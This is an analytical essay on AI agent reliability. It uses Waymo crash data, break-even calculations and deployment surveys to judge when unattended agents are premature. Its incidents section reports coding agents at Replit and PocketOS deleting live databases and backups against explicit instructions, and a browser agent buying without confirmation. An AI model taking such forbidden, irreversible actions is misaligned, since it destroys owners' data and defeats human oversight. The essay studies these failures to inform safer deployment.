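The mix of remaining crashes also differs from that of human drivers. Waymo has 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. In most of these rear-end crashes, another vehicle hits the driverless car. Jang found that driverless cars rear-end another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they are rear-ended.

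### How Waymo got there

Waymo began as a Google project whose cars drove 1.3 million miles from 2009 to 2015 with trained operators ready to take over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, which the company published in 2020, analyzes 6.1 million supervised miles. It also counts collisions that simulations showed would have happened if the driver hadn't taken over.

Waymo's public driverless service opened in Phoenix in 2020 and covered only 74,000 miles that year. San Francisco followed in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. By 2024, the cars were driving 20.9 million miles a year in Phoenix and 13.5 million in San Francisco, but they still stayed off freeways when driverless. In *Safety performance of the Waymo rider-only automated driving system*, Victor, Kusano and colleagues reported no injuries over the first million driverless miles, though human drivers would probably have had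 only about four injury crashes over that distance.

Waymo's advantage over human drivers hasn't grown much since 2023, when the company reported 85% fewer injury crashes after 7 million miles. The figure is now 82%. Waymo mostly reached its present level of safety before it let the cars drive widely on their own, and then extended the service to more places and conditions at roughly the same failure rate.

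A modest mileage record did little to protect Cruise, a driverless car company owned by General Motors, from the consequences of one bad failure. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed beneath a Cruise car. The car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise stopped driverless operations that month, and General Motors closed the company the following year.

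### From cars to software agents

An owner could introduce an agent in the same way. The agent would first propose refunds for a person to approve, and the owner would count the proposals the person had to change. It would then issue small refunds of one type on its own, and take on another type only if its failure rate held steady. The owner would also have to record how many requests the agent handled, because a list of failures isn't enough to calculate a failure rate. Similarly, Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) notes that Waymo's rivals don't publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates from the federal reports.

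Waymo's five nines per trip measure how rarely a trip injures someone. Leaving a passenger on the wrong corner doesn't count as a failure, so the figure isn't evidence that an agent could complete 99.999% of its tasks. The fair comparison is with an agent's rate of serious harm.

A driverless car's failures are also easier to find than an AI agent's. The car's sensors usually register a collision, and anyone hurt is likely to report it. Most of the failed business tasks that Li and colleagues examined looked finished, so an agent's owner would have to check a random sample of completed work to learn the true failure rate.

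The biggest difference may be how well a record transfers from one kind of work to another. Waymo's injury rate in Los Angeles, its worst city, is only 1.7 times the rate in Austin, its best. The LongCat model failed 34 times as often on airline tasks as on telecoms support, although faulty answer keys may explain part of that. An agent's owner may need a new record for each type of request, whereas Waymo could treat a new city as more of the same job.

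AI agents can build field records much faster than driverless cars, which need years of real traffic to establish their injury rate. A company can also reverse many of an agent's mistakes, but it can't undo a crash.

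## Agents in use, and which deployments are premature

The more harm an agent's mistakes can do, the more reliable it must be before its owner should let it act alone, and mistakes usually do more harm when the company can't undo them.

### The break-even rule

Suppose an agent gains its owner G when it completes a task correctly and loses L when it fails. If it succeeds with probability p, the average result per task is

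pG − (1 − p)L

which is positive only if

p > L / (G + L)

If a failure loses 99 times as much as a success gains, the agent has to succeed more than 99% of the time to produce a net gain, and more than 99.9% of the time if a failure loses 999 times as much. For a loss L per failure and a gain G per success, the break-even success rate has log₁₀(1 + L/G) nines, so each tenfold increase in L/G adds about one nine.

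Suppose a shop wants an agent to handle refund requests (the dollar figures here are invented). The agent saves $5 of staff time per request, but a wrong refund or a wrong refusal costs $95 on average, including the complaint and the work of putting it right. The break-even success rate is 95 / (5 + 95), or 95%. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would lose the shop $5 per request on average. At 80%, which is about what agents score on published retail tests, it would lose $15.

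### Adding a reviewer

In reviewed use, a person checks the agent's output before it takes effect. Let each check cost C, and let the reviewer miss a share m of the errors. When the reviewer catches an error, staff do the task themselves, so the agent gains nothing. The average result per task becomes

pG − (1 − p)mL − C

and the break-even success rate becomes

(mL + C) / (G + mL)

Suppose a check costs the shop $1 and misses 21% of errors (m = 0.21), as the hospital pharmacists did when they checked technicians' work. The break-even rate then falls from 95% to 84%.

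| Agent's success rate | Unattended, per request | Reviewed, per request |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | −$15.00 | −$0.99 |
| 90% | −$5.00 | $1.51 |
| 95% | $0.00 | $2.75 |
| 98% | $3.00 | $3.50 |
| 99% | $4.00 | $3.75 |
| 99.9% | $4.90 | $3.98 |

If a typical error costs about $95, a reviewer costs more than the errors they prevent once the agent's success rate exceeds about 98.7%. Removing the reviewer can therefore be a sound decision at 99% (two nines). If an error cost $9,500, the reviewer would still be well worth paying at that success rate.

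The least certain number is m. At a 90% success rate, the reviewer has to catch at least 63% of the errors for the arrangement to pay, but people who approve one correct answer after another may stop looking closely. A reviewer who relies heavily on the agent's work and misses 55% of errors, like the checker in the THERP example, would turn the shop's gain of $1.51 into a loss of about $1.70.

Professional firms let errors through too. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) mentions a report Deloitte Australia prepared for the government that cited nonexistent works and included a made-up quotation from a court. The errors apparently came from an AI. Anyone at the firm could have looked up the references before the report went out.

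### When the average hides a ruinous loss

Suppose the shop's agent reaches 99% and earns $4 per request unattended, but once in a million requests it does something that costs $2 million, such as deleting the customer database. This risk adds $2 to the average cost of a request, so the agent is still worth using under the rule. With 100,000 requests a year, the shop would make $400,000 in most years but have about a 10% chance each year of losing $2 million. If the shop couldn't survive that loss, the average profit would be a poor reason to take the risk.

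Testing wouldn't help much, because the shop would need about 3 million requests without a disaster to show that the rate was as low as one in a million. According to Pan, Hong and Xie, agents commonly fail this way, with most failures harmless and a few catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would make an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time look good, even if it did catastrophic harm the other 1%.

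It's usually easier to prevent a ruinous loss than to estimate its probability. For example, a refund agent doesn't need permission to delete the customer database, and if it lacks that permission, there is no need to estimate how often it would do so.

### How companies use agents

Many companies already limit how much their agents do before a person steps in. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in production or in a pilot. Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Of the 31 who described how they evaluate their agent, 74% rely on people to judge its output, and 52% use an AI model as a judge, often alongside people.

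Short runs keep errors from compounding, and the teams also limit the damage from mistakes. One agent investigates faults in live systems but can only write bug reports for engineers. Others make changes in an isolated copy of the system, where automatic checks run before anything goes live. About half of the surveyed agents serve their companies' own employees, who are better placed than customers to notice a mistake.

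Few of these companies could say how many nines of reliability their agents have, because 15 of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with known answers. One team's AI agent for insurance gets feedback only when a mistake causes a financial loss or delays a patient's approval. The percentages are rough because the samples are small and the respondents came largely through the researchers' own networks, and they don't cover anything after November 2025, when the study ended.

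More companies have adopted agents since then. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports on a survey by the consultancy McKinsey. In organisations with revenues over $1 billion, 40% of respondents said they were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. In smaller organisations, the figure stayed at 22%.

Surveys are less consistent about how much freedom the agents have. Salivio (2026), in *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*, describes a survey of 1,100 technology workers by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Most of their organisations still limited agents' autonomy, and 82% of respondents worried about accuracy and security. But Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, covers a survey of 3,600 decision-makers in which more than half said their AI can act on its own. Both findings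 can be true, because a company could let an agent do one small job unsupervised and still restrict its agents everywhere else.

The most specific figures come from the news site VentureBeat, which surveyed 140 of its readers and panel members in August 2026. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 32% let some low-risk agents change live systems with no human review, and another 24% were building towards it. The total of 56% was down from 75% in July, but the two surveys had different, self-selected respondents, so the drop is weak evidence that attitudes changed across the market.

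In the same survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test agents before release said that, in the past year, an agent or AI feature had passed those tests and then caused a failure that reached customers. This figure doesn't measure how often releases fail, because an organisation with one bad release in a hundred counts the same as one with ten. But it suggests that passing a company's own tests is a poor reason to remove the reviewer.

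Companies' own accounts mostly describe people making the final decision. In *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, Lorica (2026) collects several of these accounts and warns that most of the results come from vendors or the companies themselves. At Duke Energy, agents coordinate simulations for planning the electricity grid, and engineers review the results and decide. Lyft's agents pass cases involving fraud or safety to people. DBS Bank uses chains of 70 to 80 agents to help prepare credit memos, and its staff are responsible for the final analysis. They need to be, because if each memo passed through 75 agents that were each independently right 99% of the time, fewer than half the memos would be free of errors.

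### Approving actions or watching them

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on nearly a million tool calls, which are individual actions taken by customers' agents running on its models. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Claude classified the calls without seeing the customers' whole systems, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the results. The 0.8% figure is per action, so a task with 100 actions would include nearly one irreversible action on average.

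People were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. Among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, newcomers let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had used it for 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers.

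Anthropic interprets this as a shift in supervision from approving each action to watching and stepping in. It argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters. That is reasonable for code that a programmer can restore with one command, but some of the worst incidents were over before anyone could have intervened.

### Incidents

Rabanser and colleagues open their paper with three failures. An AI assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A New York City government chatbot advised businesses to do illegal things. The first two agents got past safeguards their owners thought they had: an instruction and a confirmation step. The chatbot only gave advice, but nobody checked it before a business owner read it.

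In April 2026, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a credential problem during a routine task in the test environment of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. It responded by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway that held both the company's live database and its backups. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. PC Gamer quoted the company's head, Jer Crane, as saying the deletion took a single command and nine seconds.

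Accounts of the damage differ. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, while PC Gamer reports that the incident ended happily because Railway stepped in. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, say that recovery took more than two days and relied partly on a three-month-old backup, and that some recent data was permanently lost.

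This design broke aviation's fail-safe principle, because one command could destroy the data and the backups together. The only safeguard was an instruction to the agent, which is no protection if the agent fails to follow instructions. A backup in a separate account would have limited the damage to a short disruption.

The agents in these stories often act quickly. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* describes an agent that allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. Someone watching might have saved some of the files, but saving all of them would have required the agent to get approval before deleting anything.

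Halamish and Tokarev work for Cyera, a data security company, and have made the largest count so far. They started with 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, used Claude to sort them, and reviewed the results by hand. They ended up with 344 verified cases of damage by agents in businesses, 188 of which involved no outside attacker. Among the cases with real damage were:

| Damage | Cases |
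|---|---|
| Deleted data or code | 65 |
| Systems or vehicles out of service | 30 |
| False or corrupted records that nobody noticed at first | 23 |
| Money lost or wasted | 19 |

The count is rough. The published categories add up to 218 cases, which matches neither total, and they include stranded robotaxis as well as software agents. Cyera also sells protection against this kind of damage.

A bigger problem is that nobody knows how many times agents ran without incident. If the 65 deletions came from 65,000 unattended runs, agents avoided deletions in 99.9% of runs (three nines), but if they came from 65 million runs, the figure is 99.9999% (six nines). Companies also keep many incidents quiet, and failures that go unnoticed because the task looks finished are probably the most undercounted. Pan, Hong and Xie use incident reports only to classify causes, and want public registries to record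 how many systems are running and how much work they do.

The rise in reports is just as hard to interpret. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp increase from December. Agents may have become more dangerous, but coding agents also became much more popular around that time, so the number of incidents would have grown even if the failure rate had fallen.

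Incidents can still show that a failure is possible and how it happens. With that information, an owner can check whether one command can delete their own backups.

### A 1% failure rate across ten million users

If ten million people each have an agent take one action a day, and 1% of actions fail, there are 100,000 failures a day.

| Success rate | Failures a day across all users | One user sees a failure about every |
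|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100,000 | 100 days |
| 99.9% | 10,000 | 3 years |
| 99.999% | 100 | 274 years |

A success rate that seems high enough to a user can seem too low to the company that runs the agent. If the agent handles 10 million tasks a day at five nines (99.999%), hardly any user would ever see a failure, but the company would have 100 every day. To expect only one a year, it would need about nine and a half nines.

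The break-even rule holds at any scale, because successes multiply along with failures. At a 99% success rate, those users also get 9.9 million correct actions a day. Scale does change how the company should treat rare events. A disaster that happens once in a million actions would happen ten times a day, so the company has to prevent it even though no individual user would worry about it. Many failures may also happen together, since one faulty update could affect all ten million users at once.

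### Work that pays off with few nines

Agents have done valuable work at success rates far below what engineers would normally accept. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Claude translated about 535,000 lines in 11 days with one engineer supervising.

That is nearly 49,000 lines a day. The engineer would have had to read 1.7 lines a second for eight hours a day to review them all, so most of the checking had to be automatic. Translation suits automatic checking because the old program defines what the new one should do, and engineers can run the same tests on both. Even if 99.9% of the lines (three nines) were correct, Claude's first draft would have had more than 500 faulty lines, but a faulty line that fails a test only needs another attempt.

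When people check an agent's work, it can save time at even lower success rates if checking is easy. Lorica reports that Trane Technologies, which makes heating and cooling equipment, cut a 20-minute diagnosis to about 20 seconds in an internal benchmark. Suppose a technician needs two minutes to check the agent's diagnosis and always spots a wrong one. The agent saves time overall if it's right more than about 10% of the time (0.05 nines).

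In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 83% of respondents who had compared their agent with other software or with human workers preferred the agent. However, their projects had reached at least the pilot stage, and teams that gave up earlier might answer differently.

Anthropic argues that agents can already handle more autonomy than people give them. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The company also points out that even the longest runs last about 45 minutes, although METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 can do tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

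The staff figures are decent evidence that the company's own engineers could supervise the agent a little less. The comparison with METR is weaker because, as Anthropic acknowledges, it sets the agent's running time against human working time. METR's estimate is also for a 50% success rate, which by the break-even rule justifies unattended work only if a failure does no more harm than a success does good.

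### Utah's staged release

Utah is trying a more cautious way to remove the reviewer. On October 5, 2026, the state began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

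By the rule of three, 100 prescriptions reviewed without finding an error would put the error rate below about 3%. Five hundred would put it below about 0.6%, which is a success rate above about 99.4%, or 2.2 nines. These bounds assume that the physician notices every error. If the physician missed 21% of errors, as the hospital pharmacists did, the 0.6% bound would rise to about 0.76%.

To demonstrate three nines, the physician would need to review another 2,500 prescriptions without finding an error. At 50 a week (an invented sample size), that would take nearly a year. If the company switched models in the meantime, it would have to start again or argue that the old record still applied.

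The plan is defensible because it covers only a short list of treatments. A poor choice of acne cream is unlikely to do lasting harm, so an error rate of 0.6% may be acceptable. The same schedule would be reckless for blood thinners, where a wrong dose can kill. Staged release limits the damage an agent can do before its owner knows its failure rate, but 500 cases are too few for any use that needs 99.9% reliability.

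### Is three to five nines the right threshold?

Rabanser and colleagues set their threshold of three to five nines for unattended, high-stakes work at the level where they would stop worrying whether an agent's failures are predictable. They rejected the view that people could tolerate a 1% error rate even if the errors were completely unpredictable.

By the break-even rule, three nines is the right threshold if a failure costs 999 times what a success gains, and five nines if it costs 99,999 times as much. Some ordinary office work falls in this range. An agent that saves $5 of staff time on a $50,000 payment needs four nines if a payment to the wrong account can't be recovered. The shop's refunds fall well below this range, because an error would have to cost about $5,000 before the agent needed three nines.

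A fixed threshold also doesn't account for the mistakes of the people an agent would replace. If the shop's staff get 2% of refunds wrong and each mistake also costs $95, using an agent avoids $1.90 of human error per request. That lowers the break-even success rate from 95% to about 93%.

A success-rate threshold also doesn't account for the severity of failures. An agent that fails on 1% of tasks and loses at most $50 per failure costs no more than 50 cents a task in errors. One that just meets a 99.9% threshold but loses $2,000 per failure costs $2 a task. A developer could also meet a threshold without improving the agent by redefining the task. If a job has ten parts, reporting the success rate per part instead of for the whole job adds about one nine to the reported rate.

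These objections are right about what makes an agent profitable, but profit leaves out other people's losses. A shop that wrongly refuses a $200 refund keeps the $200, so its accounts may show the error as a gain. L should include what the customer loses, and a company has little reason to estimate that loss generously. Since a regulator can't easily audit every company's guess at L, it can ask for a test on 3,000 tasks instead.

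A fixed threshold therefore makes most sense as a minimum where outsiders bear the losses, and much less as a general test of whether an agent is worth using. Princeton's *Key Findings*, a page on the team's reliability dashboard, calls an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably "unacceptable" for unattended work such as customer service. That is true if a failure does more than nine times as much harm as a success does good, as it often will in customer service. That judgment would be too strict for an agent that sorts a company's internal emails into folders.

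### Four classes of use

The table compares the reliability each class of use needs with what agents have shown in published tests. The ranges for the first three classes come from the break-even rule and depend on plausible guesses about costs. The last comes from the limits for dangerous failures in industry and aviation.

| Use | Nines needed | Nines shown | Premature now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | Up to 1 | 0.4 to 0.9 on most tests | No, if checks are cheap and catch most errors |
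| Unattended, reversible | 1 to 2 | 0.4 to 0.9 on most tests, 2.2 on one | Yes for mixed requests, no for narrow tasks with a proven record |
| Unattended, irreversible | 3 to 5 if a failure is costly | 2.2 at best | Yes, unless hard limits keep the total loss small |
| Safety-critical | 5 to 9 per hour, for dangerous failures | Not measured | Yes, unless independent protection can stop the agent's mistakes |

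**Reviewed use** covers most of what companies report doing and is generally not premature. It isn't worthwhile when the reviewer has to redo the work to know whether it's right, because checking then takes as much work as the agent saves, and the agent would have to succeed 100% of the time to break even. Relying on a reviewer is also premature if nobody has measured what share of errors they catch. An owner can measure this by adding known errors to the review queue and counting how many the reviewer finds.

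**Unattended and reversible use** includes labelling support tickets or updating records that keep a full history. If a correct label saves one minute and a wrong one wastes nine, the agent needs a 90% success rate to break even. Agents have exceeded that on narrow tasks with clear rules, such as the telecoms support test, but not on most mixed workloads.

A mistake can be reversed only if someone finds it. If the owner checks a random 5% of finished tasks, the agent would have to make the same kind of mistake about 59 times before there was a 95% chance that the sample included at least one instance. If 59 such mistakes would do lasting damage, the owner should treat the task as irreversible.

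**Unattended and irreversible use** is premature for payments, purchases and data deletion when a single failure could be expensive. No agent has shown 99.9% reliability (three nines) in the published tests, and few of those tests have enough tasks to show it. Owners can often avoid the problem by requiring a person to approve only the irreversible actions. If these make up 0.8% of actions, as in Anthropic's data, a person would approve about one action in 125. The system that carries out the action has to enforce the approval, because an agent can ignore an instruction to ask first.

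A spending limit can also lower the success rate an agent needs to one that current models reach. If the shop's agent saves $5 per request and can never lose more than $50 on one, it breaks even at a 91% success rate. The limit needs to cover total spending as well as each action. Halamish and Tokarev describe a software loop that made 2.3 million paid requests over one weekend, each presumably cheap.

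**Safety-critical use** is premature wherever the agent would be the last safeguard against injury or death. Nobody has measured how often language-model agents fail dangerously per hour of such work, and tests with a few hundred tasks couldn't support a claim of five nines. Waymo's record doesn't provide this measurement because it comes from a purpose-built driving system. An agent could still control a process if a separate safeguard could stop it from doing harm, or it could advise the people in charge. Duke Energy's agents advise engineers on the electricity grid. Because the engineers make the decisions, the agents need only the reliability required for reviewed use.
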